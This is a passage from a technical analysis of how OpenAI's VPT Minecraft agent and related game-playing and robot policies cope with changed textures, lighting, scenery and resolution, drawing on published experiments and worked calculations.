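Nobody knows how often this happened, because web videos have no record of the true key presses to compare with the labels. OpenAI measured the IDM's accuracy on contractor recordings, which had the same settings as its training data. Training the IDM on more than about 100 hours of contractor play hardly helped. The labels may already have been good enough, or the remaining errors may have come from differences between contractor recordings and web video, which more contractor recordings couldn't fix.

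### Loss on the contractor recordings

OpenAI's training records for VPT contain something close to a natural experiment on how the model responds to a different look. As the policy trained for 30 epochs, or passes through the web data, OpenAI measured its loss (how badly it predicted the players' actions) on two sets of recordings that it hadn't trained on. One set was web videos with labels from the IDM. The other was the contractor play that OpenAI had used to train the IDM, with the true key presses.

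The policy's prediction loss on unseen web videos kept falling throughout training, while its loss on the contractor recordings fell at first, then began to rise after 7 epochs. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* suggests that the contractors may have played differently from people who post videos, or that their recordings may have looked different in some way that mattered.

When the policy itself played, though, the rates at which it collected and crafted items levelled off about a third of the way through training and didn't notably decline afterwards. Snapshots from later in training also did better than earlier ones after OpenAI fine-tuned both on house-building.

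A rising loss is compatible with this, because loss also depends on how confident a policy is. Imagine that a policy has to choose between two actions and favours the right one 90% of the time. If it gives its favourite a probability of 0.9, the average loss is

$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx 0.33.$$

If it becomes more confident and gives the same favourite a probability of 0.99, the average loss rises to

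$$-0.9\ln 0.99 - 0.1\ln 0.01 \approx 0.47,$$

even though it is right exactly as often. Some of the rise on the contractor recordings could be overconfidence of this kind.

### Why did the smallest model play best?

OpenAI also trained two smaller versions of the policy, with 71 million and 248 million weights, and compared them with the half-billion-weight model. The ranking depended on what the team measured:

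| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on unseen web video | 0.5B | 248M | 71M |
| Loss on contractor recordings | 71M | 248M | 0.5B |
| Crafting in the test game | 71M | 248M | 0.5B |
| Play after fine-tuning on house-building | 0.5B | 248M | 71M |
| Loss on contractor recordings after that fine-tuning | 0.5B | 248M | 71M |

Without fine-tuning, the smallest model even made some wooden tools, which the largest one never did. After fine-tuning, the order reversed completely.

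OpenAI's explanation is that the larger models may have "overfocus[ed] on the visual peculiarities" of the web videos, which would have made them worse at both predicting contractors' actions and playing the test game. The contractor recordings and the test game came from the same game engine, and their images could differ visibly from the web videos. On this account, the larger models had also learned more about Minecraft, and that knowledge became useful once their early image-processing layers adjusted, quickly, to the game engine's footage during fine-tuning.

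The best evidence for this comes from contractor recordings that had nothing to do with house-building. After just a few steps of fine-tuning, all three models predicted the general play in those recordings much better, and the larger models now did best. The improvement might come from learning how the game engine's images look, since learning to build a house wouldn't obviously help a model predict how someone chops trees or explores.

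Small differences between images may also matter to these networks. CraftJarvis' *General Information*, which documents a later Minecraft toolkit called MineStudio, warns that a policy may perform poorly if the software shrinks its images by a different method from the one used in training. Most people would struggle to see the difference between the resulting images.

But OpenAI calls its own investigation "not conclusive", and there are several other ways to explain the results.

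Contractors didn't play like people making videos. OpenAI asked them to spend time chopping trees, and at one point to record at least half of their play in the first 30 minutes of a new world. A larger model could learn the habits of video makers more precisely and so predict contractors' actions less well. It might also craft less in the test game because it was imitating people who spent more time on other things. Fine-tuning on house-building data would change the model's habits, since many of the contractors began by crafting tools.

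The IDM's labels for the web video included mistakes, while the contractor recordings had the true key presses. A larger model could have learned to reproduce the IDM's mistakes more exactly, which would lower its loss on web video and raise it on contractor play. Deleting the idle frames could have had a similar effect. If OpenAI left such frames in the contractor recordings, a policy that had learned to predict idling very rarely would have a high loss on each one.

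The largest model trained for 30 epochs, so it had twice as long to specialise in web video as the 71M and 248M models, which trained for 15. Training length can't explain why the 71M model beat the 248M one, but those two also had different learning rates and batch sizes. OpenAI trained each model only once because of the cost, and argued that results usually vary little between training runs. Averaging over many games evens out differences between individual worlds, but it doesn't show whether a second 71M model would have done as well as the first.

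Fine-tuning on house-building changed the look of the footage, the players' habits and the source of the labels at the same time, so any of these changes could explain the reversal. Comparing the two fine-tuning experiments doesn't show which one did. When OpenAI fine-tuned the largest model on web videos of the opening minutes of new games, the model made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as before, compared with 213 times as many after fine-tuning on the house-building recordings. This gap could arise because the unfamiliar look of the game engine had held the model back, or because the model benefited from accurate labels or from watching people who went straight to work with wood.

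OpenAI's explanation also doesn't establish that larger models generally depend more on superficial features. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing policies by behavioural cloning on more than 8,300 hours of human play. In a controlled toy setting, they found that more data and deeper networks made the policy more causal, meaning that it responded more to what determines the right action and less to things that merely accompany it. The two findings don't directly conflict, because OpenAI's larger models had wider layers but no more of them, while Yue and colleagues varied depth.

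If OpenAI is right, the result is still worrying for anyone who wants to install a resource pack. The test game used Minecraft's default textures, as most of the web videos probably did, and a brightness chosen to match the videos. The remaining visual differences must have been fairly subtle, such as blur from video compression, yet they would have been enough to make the largest model perform worse than one with a seventh of its weights. New textures are a much bigger change. However, the models adapted to the game engine within a few steps of fine-tuning, so they might also adapt quickly to a resource pack if fine-tuned on recordings of people playing with it.

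The diamond-mining agent saw even less variety in the last stage of its training. It practiced in the test game with a single brightness setting, field of view and set of textures, and this practice lasted more than three times as long as all the web footage. An extra training term kept the agent close to the earlier policy, but it compared the two only on images from that practice. If the earlier policy had learned from web videos how to play with other textures, nothing in the later training protected that ability.

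## How have Minecraft agents fared when scenery, light or textures changed?

VPT's training records provide only limited evidence of how it would cope with changes in Minecraft's appearance. Researchers have tested other trained Minecraft agents more directly, by putting them in new weather, lighting and terrain. They have also replaced the game's textures, but in competitions where every agent learned the game from scratch with the new textures. The closest test of VPT replaced a few seconds of its view with solid red. Nobody appears to have tested a policy trained on human video zero-shot with an unfamiliar resource pack.

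### MineDojo's 27 unseen conditions

The most useful measurements come from MineDojo. Fan and colleagues used MineCLIP's scores as rewards and its image encoder to turn each frame into 512 numbers as input to the policy. They trained the agents by reinforcement learning, then tested them without fine-tuning in 27 unseen combinations of weather, lighting and terrain.

The four tasks were milking a cow, killing a cow, killing a spider and killing a zombie. The agents started with the equipment they needed, such as an empty bucket or a diamond sword. In the cow tasks, pigs and sheep stood nearby as distractions, and an agent failed if it didn't act on the cow.

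For comparison, a second set of agents used the image encoder from ordinary CLIP, which had not been trained on MineDojo's videos. MineCLIP's encoder began as a copy of CLIP's, and the team retrained only its last two layers, using 640,000 short YouTube clips and their transcripts.

The table gives average percentage success rates over three training runs, each tested on 200 episodes. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across the runs.

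| Task | MineCLIP, training conditions | MineCLIP, unseen conditions | Ordinary CLIP, training conditions | Ordinary CLIP, unseen conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 64.8 ± 31.3 | 90.0 ± 0.4 | 29.2 ± 3.7 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 55.9 ± 7.2 | 72.7 ± 3.5 | 16.7 ± 1.6 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 ± 13.0 | 62.1 ± 29.7 | 79.5 ± 2.5 | 54.2 ± 9.6 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 ± 10.6 | 39.9 ± 25.3 | 50.2 ± 7.5 | 30.8 ± 14.4 |

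With ordinary CLIP, the agents' success rate fell by two-thirds at milking cows and by more than three-quarters at hunting them. With MineCLIP, it stayed about the same on average at milking and fell by a third at hunting. Fan and colleagues conclude that training on varied YouTube video is important for handling new visual conditions.

Some of these averages are very uncertain, though. Three runs that succeeded 90%, 82% and 22% of the time would produce roughly the first figure in the table, and 64.5% wouldn't describe any of them. A rough way to judge a drop is to compare it with its standard error. For two averages of three runs each, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, this is

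$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{3}}.$$

For hunting cows with MineCLIP, the drop is 27.6 points and the standard error about 5.8, so the agents almost certainly got worse. For zombies, the drop is only 7.4 points and the standard error 15.8, so the true effect could be zero or a large loss. The spider result is nearly as uncertain, as is the apparent stability at milking cows. These standard errors are approximate because the formula treats the two tests as independent, although the same agents presumably took both.

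Ordinary CLIP lost 61 and 56 points on the cow tasks, with standard errors of about 2. MineCLIP's advantage is therefore convincing for hunting cows and likely for milking them, but the data aren't enough to establish it for either monster.

The encoder may not explain all of that advantage, because the two sets of agents were trained differently. The MineCLIP agents learned by practising in the game, while the ordinary-CLIP agents learned by imitation. An agent that practises gets into awkward positions and learns to get out of them, but an imitator may have seen only runs that went well, so one wrong turn in unfamiliar scenery could leave it in a position it doesn't know how to handle. Training both sets in the same way would have separated the effect of the encoder from that of practice.

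Besides the image, the MineCLIP agents received their coordinates, the direction they were facing and the names of the blocks in a 3×3×3 cube around them, so they weren't pixel-based policies. Darkness and rain don't affect this extra information, so it may have helped the agents stay oriented. New terrain could have hindered them by introducing unfamiliar block names.

The changes affected more than the game's appearance. Hills and water get in the way of an agent chasing a cow. If Fan and colleagues varied the lighting by changing the time of day, the monsters would have behaved differently too, because zombies burn in sunlight and spiders don't usually attack unprovoked in daylight. They report one average for all 27 combinations, which doesn't separate the effect of lighting from that of terrain. The textures stayed the same, so cows kept their ordinary hides even in rain or on unfamiliar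 ground.

The experiment tells us only a limited amount about VPT, mainly because human video shaped the MineCLIP agents' encoder and rewards but not their choice of actions. It is some evidence that a network trained on large amounts of Minecraft video can learn visual features that remain useful when the weather or light changes. It doesn't test whether behavioural cloning on such video produces a policy that still plays well after those changes.

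Tests of MineCLIP as a judge of task success provide a little more evidence. It was trained on YouTube videos of varying quality, then scored clean images from a simulator with no special adaptation. On four tasks, including finding an ocean and laying carpet, its judgments of success closely matched those of humans, with F1 scores (which combine missed successes and false alarms) of at least 97 out of 100. Ordinary CLIP scored 98 for finding an ocean but only 49 for finding a Nether portal, a purple gateway to another dimension. Fan and colleagues suggest that CLIP did well on oceans because real oceans have a similar texture to Minecraft's.

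Jerky movement caused MineCLIP more trouble. When agents swung the camera about during training, the footage no longer looked like smooth human play and the rewards became much less reliable. The team had to add a training term that penalised abrupt changes in the agent's action probabilities.

### Moving agents to new surroundings

*Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction* (2023) reports a similar test. An agent trained only on data from the Plains biome had to hunt sheep, cows and pigs in the Flat biome, where wolves and mushroom cows were new distractions. It succeeded about as often as an agent trained in the Flat biome. This is encouraging, but plains are already open grassland, so the scenery probably didn't change much, and the hunted animals looked the same as before.

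In *MCU*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) evaluated VPT, STEVE-1 and GROOT, an agent that takes its instructions from a video of the task. They used unmodified Minecraft and had a language model set up each task, including the biome, the weather, the agent's equipment and any nearby creatures. GROOT attempted six of the tasks in a simple and a hard version, with ten random seeds for each. A vision-language model scored its progress from 0 to 1 using sampled frames.

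GROOT's average progress fell from 0.50 in the simple versions to 0.36 in the hard ones. The largest drop, from 0.85 to 0.50, was in a task that only required getting into a bed. The bed stood directly in front of the agent on an empty plain in the simple version, while the hard version put the bed and the agent inside a house, where GROOT sometimes clicked on a chest instead of the bed or walked out of the door. Progress at fighting skeletons also fell, from 0.56 to 0.30, while progress at mining iron ore rose slightly.

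GROOT may have mistaken a chest for a bed because of how the scene looked, but the house also gave it more things to click on and a way out, so the hard version changed more than the game's appearance. The bed itself looked the same in both versions, so a purely visual explanation would have to involve the surroundings. Zheng and colleagues conclude that GROOT hadn't learned the skill robustly. If so, a new bed texture might well confuse it, but they didn't test one.

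### New textures in competitions

Competition organisers have also changed how blocks and targets look. In 2018, Microsoft and its partners ran MARLÖ, a competition in which agents played three games in Minecraft with or against each other. According to *The Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Malmö (MARLÖ) Competition* (2019), participants didn't know the games' final settings in advance.

The Bielefeld University team that won a Minecraft multi-agent reinforcement learning challenge reused patterns of action from recordings of human players in different environments. In Microsoft Research's *Winners announced in multi-agent reinforcement learning challenge*, the team's supervisor, Andrew Melnik, said the hardest part of the contest was the changes in the look of the targets, surroundings, weather and light. Katja Hofmann, who led the research on Microsoft's Minecraft platform, said that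 generalisation across task variants and agents was "nowhere near solved". The announcement gives no scores, so it doesn't show how much the visual changes affected performance.

The MineRL competitions of 2019 and 2020 did publish scores. Teams had to build an agent that could obtain a diamond, and the organisers gave them a large set of recordings of human play to train it on. The agents saw a 64×64-pixel image, smaller than VPT's, and received a list of the relevant items they were carrying.

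*Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) describes the first contest. In the opening round, teams submitted agents they had trained themselves. In the final round, they submitted only their training code, and the organisers ran it from random weights for at most six days and 8 million frames (about 110 hours of play). The organisers also altered the action space and used a texture pack that no team had seen. They deleted any file larger than 4 megabytes to stop teams from submitting pretrained networks.

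This design helped catch entries that relied on hand-written knowledge of Minecraft, such as a rule for finding brown tree trunks. It doesn't show what happens when a trained policy meets new textures. Let $A(f)$ be the policy that training code $A$ produces when $f$ draws the game, and let $J(\pi, f)$ again be the average reward of policy $\pi$. With $f$ for the ordinary textures and $f'$ for the new ones, the two quantities are

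$$\text{MineRL final: } J(A(f'),\, f') \qquad\qquad \text{zero-shot test: } J(A(f),\, f')$$

An agent trained from scratch on changed textures can score high even when an agent trained on the original textures scores close to zero on them. A network that starts from random weights can learn that tree trunks are blue as easily as that they are brown, but one trained only with brown trunks may never approach a blue one.

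In 2019, the top score rose from 48.42 in the first round to 61.61 in the final. In 2020, it rose from 19.84 to 72.51, according to Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021) in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*. Agents earned points the first time they reached each milestone in an episode. Under the 2020 points table, an agent that always made a furnace and a stone pickaxe but got no further would have averaged 99. No team obtained a diamond in either year.

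These teams appear on the published leaderboards for both rounds:

| Year | Team | First round | Final round, new textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | CDS | 29.62 | 61.61 |
| 2019 | mc_rl | 27.43 | 42.41 |
| 2019 | i4DS | 23.96 | 40.80 |
| 2019 | CraftRL | 33.15 | 23.81 |
| 2019 | UEFDRL | 21.70 | 17.90 |
| 2019 | TD240 | 17.12 | 15.19 |
| 2020 | cit-ec.de | 6.40 | 72.51 |
| 2020 | HelloWorld | 19.84 | 39.55 |
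| 2020 | michal_opanowicz | 9.29 | 13.29 |
| 2020 | NoActionWasted | 16.48 | 12.79 |

Six of the ten improved, so the new textures didn't stop these methods from learning. The table can't show whether the textures made learning harder, because teams could rework their code between rounds. The team cit-ec.de improved the most, after switching from pure imitation to a combination of imitation and practice. It trained a network to mark the parts of an image that predicted reward, and the network learned to pick out tree trunks without anyone labelling them. A method like that can find the trunks under new textures if it is trained on those textures.

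In 2019, the second-placed team, mc_rl, scored 42.41 in the final with an agent trained entirely on the human recordings, with no practice in the game. Guss and colleagues describe the organisers altering both the game and the recordings for the final round in 2019 and 2020. The agent had therefore learned from human play redrawn in the new textures, so its score is not a zero-shot test of how it handles unfamiliar ones. VPT's web videos could not be redrawn this way because they have no log of what was happening in the game.

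The 2020 final is even harder to interpret as a test of appearance, because the organisers changed the game's dynamics and the effects of actions along with the textures. Throughout the contest they also disguised the actions and the inventory list as strings of 64 numbers, to prevent teams from writing rules about particular items. Guss and colleagues conclude that the successful entries were robust to a shift in domain. That is a fair description of the training code, but it is little evidence of robustness in the agents, because each had trained under the conditions of the final.

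In 2019 the organisers gave teams a second set of textures, the validation pack, so they could check whether their approach would carry over to a new look. A team could have used it for a zero-shot test by training an agent with the ordinary textures and then switching packs. The organisers don't mention any team doing this in their summaries of the leading entries, nine in 2019 and seven in 2020. If such results exist, they are most likely in the teams' own papers.

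### Showing VPT a red screen

Jucys and colleagues replaced 128 of the frames shown to the trained VPT agent with pure red, starting at frame 150, to imitate someone shining a laser pointer into a robot's camera. VPT's memory holds 128 frames, so the red frames pushed every ordinary frame out of it.

Once the normal picture returned, the probability of attacking went back to nearly 100% within a few frames. The probabilities of camera movements took much longer to recover.

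The researchers say the timing may explain this. The agent was looking at a tree, so it could keep chopping without using earlier frames. With a tree straight ahead, VPT often gives attacking a probability above 99.99%. Its camera movements are less certain, and the researchers suspect that uncertain choices are easier to disturb in general. Consistent with this, when they switched off individual outputs of the network's attention heads, which select information from earlier frames, the probability of attacking changed noticeably only if the agent had been undecided.

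VPT's recovery from the red screen is weak evidence about how it would handle resource packs, because it recovered only after the ordinary picture came back. With a resource pack, that picture would never return, and within 6.4 seconds the agent would have only unfamiliar frames in memory from which to choose its next action. VPT also depends heavily on that memory. When Jucys and colleagues reset the memory at every step, the agent could barely chop one log and crafted nothing, even though each image was normal.

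They also tried two smaller changes. In one, they replaced a single frame near the start of an episode with a picture of the open inventory. One attention head concentrated on that frame for most of the time it stayed in memory. Faint effects lasted even longer, changing the probabilities of the agent's choices by only about 0.1%. In the other, they showed the agent the first frame of an episode 1,000 times in a row, and one attention head still attended to every fourth frame. Because the frames were identical, this pattern must come from the network itself.

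In all these experiments the team looked at what the network attended to or how its action probabilities changed. They didn't measure how often VPT completed its task with altered images.

### Has anyone tried a resource pack?

Four searches of the preprint server arXiv and one of the wider web, up to early December 2026, found no zero-shot test of VPT, STEVE-1 or GROOT under a resource pack. The searches didn't include the names of two newer families of Minecraft policies, ROCKET and JARVIS-VLA, so there is weaker evidence that no such test exists for them. The searches could also have missed a test in a thesis, code repository or video.

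Recent evaluations mostly don't test changes in appearance. *OpenHA* (2025) uses nearly 1,000 tasks in environments that it describes as outside the distribution of the training data, and runs each task in at least three differently generated worlds. A new world has a new layout, but its grass and stone look the same. *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (2025) makes its Minecraft tasks harder by requiring the agent to pick out a particular object ("the sheep on the right") or find one that isn't in view at the start. The benchmark by Yi and colleagues varies how much an agent can know about its surroundings.

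*Game-TARS* (2025) uses Minecraft to test the agent on "new tasks in a familiar setting" and other games to test it on unfamiliar visuals. This is a sensible way to measure general ability, but switching games changes the rules and controls as well as the visuals.

Two other benchmarks from 2026 could include changes in textures or lighting. *Mine Odyssey* tests agents' spatial intelligence, and it cites MineExplorer, which evaluates how agents explore Minecraft.

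On the forum Hacker News, Alex, a founder of the AI company Pantograph, described a Minecraft model the company had trained on about 500,000 hours of video, seven times as much as VPT. The owner of a heavily modified server asked whether it could cope with custom menus and other unusual features. Alex thought the current model probably couldn't, but expected larger ones to handle some custom worlds, since a model trained on that much video "has seen a lot of mods already". This is plausible and fits MineDojo's result for hunting cows, but Alex gave no measurements.

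Money and computing time are unlikely to explain the gap. VPT's weights are public, many resource packs are free, and according to Jucys and colleagues, one VPT episode takes about 15 minutes on an ordinary processor. At that rate, 100 episodes with the default textures and 100 with a new pack would take about 50 hours of processor time.

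## What would a resource pack or different lighting do?

Without a direct test, we can only infer how VPT would respond to an unfamiliar resource pack. The best clues are how Minecraft draws its blocks, what VPT saw in training, and how other agents performed with new textures or lighting.

### Why textures matter so much in Minecraft

Most blocks have the same shape, so iron ore differs from stone only in the pinkish flecks on its faces, and diamond ore only in its pale blue ones. A policy that can't make out those patterns can't pick out ore by sight. Other things have features that would survive a change of texture. A tree has an upright trunk under a mass of leaves, a cow has legs and wanders about, and a menu has slots in fixed places. But these features don't distinguish cows from pigs and sheep, which are also boxy and four-legged, or one menu item from another, since every item sits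 in the same square slot.

The farther away a block is, the less of its texture's detail reaches VPT. The default textures are 16 pixels across, and VPT receives a 128×128 image. At the default field of view, the face of a block three blocks away covers about 17 by 30 pixels of that image, which is enough to show an ore's flecks. At ten blocks away, it covers about 5 by 9 pixels, and the flecks mostly blend into an average colour. An item's icon in a menu covers about 6 by 11 pixels. A pack that changed the fine detail but kept each block's average colour might therefore affect VPT less than it would affect a person.

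In *Visual Encoders for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning in Modern Video Games*, Schäfer, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained small policies to chop trees by behavioural cloning on 40 minutes of OpenAI's recordings. They made heatmaps of the parts of the image that most affected each policy's actions. For most of the policies, the heatmaps highlighted wood, nearby terrain and signs of progress in chopping, although they varied a lot from image to image. A heatmap can't show whether a policy recognises wood by its colour, its pattern or the shape of the trunk.

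Another of their results hints that colour matters. Training with the random image alterations that OpenAI had used for VPT lowered the success rate in several cases, including from 24% to 14% for the best network trained from scratch. The same alterations usually helped in the shooting game *Counter-Strike*, where the test map is mostly grey. Perhaps so many things in Minecraft are identifiable by colour that changing it removes useful information. But the alterations also rotate and shift the image, so colour may not be the reason.

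### Which tasks would suffer first?

Finding ore should suffer most, because it depends almost entirely on texture. Crafting and smelting should come next, since the policy has to pick the right item from a row of tiny icons. Hunting a particular animal should suffer less, and chopping trees less still. Walking, swimming and digging straight down should suffer least, and digging down reaches stone whatever the stone looks like.

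The route to diamonds combines all of these, so small losses would compound. If the route has ten steps and a pack makes each 5% less likely to succeed, the chance of finishing would fall to $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$ of what it was. That would reduce VPT's success rate for diamonds from 20% to 12%.

Even a small drop in VPT's probability of attacking could interrupt its tree chopping. VPT usually attacks a tree with 99.99% probability at each step, so its chance of completing the 60 consecutive attacks needed for a log is $0.9999^{60} \approx 0.99$. If an unfamiliar trunk lowered the probability to 99%, that chance would fall to $0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$. The agent would have to start again on nearly half of its logs, even though attacking would still be by far the most likely action at every step.

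### Tests of other agents with new textures

The closest experiment to a resource-pack test used Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. Stanić, Tang and colleagues (*Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game*, 2022) made three new versions of its trees, cows, zombies, skeletons, stone and coal, mainly by changing their colours. They trained agents by reinforcement learning with different amounts of the new versions mixed in, then tested them in worlds with only the new versions. The scores below are a kind of geometric average of success rates on 22 achievements, over ten training runs.

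| Share of each new version in training | No memory: training mix | No memory: new versions only | With memory: training mix | With memory: new versions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.5 | 7.3 | 10.7 | 5.8 |
| 1% | 10.5 | 7.3 | 11.9 | 8.2 |
| 4% | 10.1 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 10.1 |
| 16% | 9.9 | 10.0 | 11.5 | 11.4 |

Without practice on the new versions, the agent with no memory lost 30% of its score and the agent with memory lost 46%. Stanić and colleagues think the agents were relying on chance and on objects that hadn't changed, such as water. When each new version appeared 4% of the time in training, they lost 10% and 12%.

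The Crafter results probably understate VPT's robustness, because Crafter's agents trained from scratch for only a million steps and those in the top row had seen only one version of everything. The lower rows suggest that VPT might handle a resource pack that appeared in a few percent of its videos. They don't show whether seeing several packs would prepare it for a new one, because those agents were tested on versions they had already seen.

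New textures seem to do less harm when they only change the background. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation*, Huang (2024) trained an agent on one map of the shooting game *Doom*, where it averaged 15.2 kills per two-and-a-half-minute match. New wall textures lowered the average by 11%, and changing the floor as well lowered it no further. Another agent also received a label for each pixel, such as wall, enemy or item. With new walls, its average fell by only 1% when the labels were perfect and by 5% when a neural network supplied them. Huang cautions that these results need more tests with other textures.

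*Doom*'s walls are mostly scenery, and the enemies looked the same throughout. In Minecraft, the wall is often what the player wants to mine, so the loss for mining would probably be greater than 11%. But VPT had seen far more places than Huang's agent, which had trained on just one map, and that might reduce the loss.

Changing the walls and floors also made the labelling network worse at labelling things that hadn't changed. It still labelled the new walls and floors well, but its score for the fog that appears when a player teleports fell from 0.70 to 0.34, where 1 is perfect. Similarly, a Minecraft resource pack that redrew only the grass might make it harder for a policy to spot a cow.

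*What to Ignore, What to React* (Peng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested two large robot policies, OpenVLA and π0.5, in a simulator. They had to put an object on a plate, on tables whose textures they hadn't seen during fine-tuning. OpenVLA succeeded 87% of the time and π0.5 64%. There are no directly matching figures for familiar tables, but OpenVLA reached about 90% in a separate test with familiar scenery, so the new textures probably lowered its success rate only slightly. Both policies had practised with a range of table textures, while the diamond-mining VPT agent practised with one set of block textures.

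The team raised these figures to 95% and 80% by showing each policy two images of the same situation, $o$ and $\tilde o$, with different backgrounds. During training they added the penalty

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde o)\big),$$

which grows as the policy's action probabilities for the two images diverge. A second term encouraged different actions when the target object had moved. VPT's own KL term compares two policies on one image, whereas this one compares one policy on two images. Researchers could try the same thing in Minecraft by drawing each game state with two resource packs.

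### From a new tint to swapped textures

A mild recolouring, such as yellower grass or redder wood, would probably have a small effect. Each block keeps its pattern and still looks different from its neighbours, and item icons keep their outlines and most of their colour. VPT was also trained on videos from many players with their own graphics settings, so it has probably seen similar tints. However, the Crafter results are a reason to expect some loss, because the changes in that test were also mostly to colour.

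Many packs redraw everything in a smoother or more cartoonish style but keep each block recognisable to a person. With a pack like this, VPT would probably still walk, dig and chop trees, since trunks stay brown and upright. It would probably find less ore, though that depends on whether the ore's redrawn flecks keep their colour and stand out from the stone.

Menus could be a bigger problem, because an icon of 6 by 11 pixels shows little beyond colour and a rough outline, and VPT has no other way to identify an item. Inventory displays can matter a lot in Crafter, where agents without memory scored 10.3 with the inventory on screen and 6.9 when Stanić and colleagues trained them without it.

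A photorealistic pack with shaders would probably stop VPT early, perhaps at the first tree. It changes colours, edges, shadows and movement at once, and it is the one look that OpenAI explicitly tried to exclude. VPT might handle menus better than the world outside them, because shaders normally leave menus alone and the icons change only if the pack redraws them. An agent might then craft well if given logs but be unable to find any itself.

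A policy with broader visual training might do better with a resource pack that makes Minecraft look more like a photograph. In Schäfer and colleagues' tree-chopping test, the best policy used DINOv2, an image encoder trained on real-world pictures, and succeeded 32% of the time. The encoder's features were evidently useful with Minecraft's ordinary blocky textures, the only ones tested, and might also be useful with more realistic ones.

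A pack that swaps textures between blocks would greatly reduce performance on tasks that involve those blocks and barely affect other tasks. Every texture would be familiar, so VPT should act as confidently as usual, but on the wrong blocks. If the pack also swapped the icons of planks and cobblestone, an agent trying to make a stone pickaxe would place three planks that look like cobblestone above two sticks and get a wooden pickaxe.

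### Brightness, night and shaders

The brightness setting affects dark places most, unlike OpenAI's image alterations, which multiply every pixel by the same factor of 0.8 to 1.2. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, they move a dark pixel of 0.10 only to between 0.08 and 0.12. A gamma correction, a common way to brighten images, raises each value to a power. With an exponent of 1/2.2, the same pixel becomes

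$$0.10^{1/2.2} \approx 0.35.$$

This curve is illustrative and isn't Minecraft's own formula. The same curve raises a bright pixel from 0.80 to about 0.90, well within the 0.64 to 0.96 that multiplying can produce. Training with those alterations would therefore prepare a network for a brighter field but not for a brighter cave.

Turning the brightness down could be worse, because it can destroy information. Two neighbouring dark pixels with brightnesses of 0.10 and 0.08 are about 26 and 20 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. With an exponent of 2.2 they become 2 and 1, so an edge between ore and stone that dark nearly vanishes. Turning the brightness up makes such differences larger, which is why it helps people see in caves. VPT might still do worse at first, because the caves would look much paler than most of those in its training.

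Night should be closer to VPT's training data, because many of the people in its videos presumably played through it. The diamond-mining agent may have had less practice at night recently. New worlds start in the morning, and daylight lasts about as long as one of the agent's ten-minute practice episodes, so most of the darkness in those episodes was probably underground.

Shaders can add shadows that move with the sun, reflections on water and a glow around torches. These effects change different parts of the picture by different amounts, so no single brightness curve can undo them. The edge of a shadow on the ground might also look like the boundary between two kinds of block.

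Lighting changes have greatly reduced success rates in tests on real robots. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (Sharma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAIP, an image encoder trained mostly on 32,041 hours of first-person video of people using their hands. It learned to match images with the hand movements that followed. Robot policies using CAIP learned three tasks, such as dispensing soap, from 200 demonstrations each under one lighting setup. They succeeded 81% of the time in that light, 51% when an extra lamp cast shadows over the scene, and 43% when the researchers dimmed the lights. With a rival encoder, MVP, the figures were 52%, 6% and 17%.

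*When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller test, in which a robot had to push a cube into a marked outline. The robot succeeded in four of five trials in normal light and none of three in new lighting. With an added layer that learned which parts of the image to use, it succeeded in all three. *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up in simulation, supports this result. The extra layer tripled the success rate for several image encoders under new table textures and lighting, while average success in familiar scenes barely changed, from 63% to 66%.

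These robots probably struggled more than VPT would, because each had learned its task from a few dozen to a few hundred demonstrations under one set of lights. VPT's training videos include sunny fields, dusk and torchlit caves. But VPT has no layer designed to pick out the relevant parts of the image, and training it to predict players' actions only indirectly favored ignoring the rest.

### Would VPT's video training protect it?

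Some evidence suggests that agents trained on human video would cope with such changes. CAIP, which like VPT was trained to link human video to actions, kept more than half of its success rate under both kinds of new lighting. MineDojo's agents also coped better with new conditions when hunting cows if their encoder had been trained on Minecraft videos. Practice with one kind of visual change may help with another. The two policies that Peng and colleagues trained with varied backgrounds also improved under new lighting, from 72% to 80% and from 29% to 52%, although the paired images didn't vary the lighting.

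But a large amount of video isn't enough by itself. MVP also learned from human video, by filling in hidden parts of images, but Sharma and colleagues found that it lost most of its success when the light changed. Tsagkas and colleagues reviewed earlier research on robots and concluded that the diversity of the training images matters more than whether they come from video. OpenAI's 70,000 hours cover a huge range of landscapes, times of day and ways of playing, but OpenAI preferred footage with the default look, which could hurt robustness.

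VPT should therefore tolerate changes of scenery and natural light better than changes of texture. It can probably also handle mild recolourings and whichever resource packs were popular among the people in its videos. The filtering probably removed most of the benefit for photorealistic packs. More ordinary video could even make VPT worse at handling swapped textures, by strengthening the link between each texture and its usual block.

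Model size may also matter. Schäfer and colleagues gave OpenAI's original models one minute to chop a tree. The two smaller ones succeeded 54% and 55% of the time, and the largest only 25%. This fits OpenAI's suspicion that the largest model had overfitted to the look of web video, though the other explanations for its weak crafting apply here too. If OpenAI is right, the smaller models might also perform better with a new resource pack.

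## What would a different field of view, resolution or interface size do?

A resource pack changes how things look, while a different field of view, window shape or menu size changes where they appear on the screen. VPT might then recognise a tree but turn too far or not far enough to face it, because it learned which mouse movement goes with each position on the screen.

### Aiming with a wider or narrower view

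Suppose a target is at an angle $\theta$ to the right of where the player is facing. Minecraft draws the world in perspective, so the target appears at

$$x = \frac{\tan\theta}{\tan(f/2)\cdot W/H},$$

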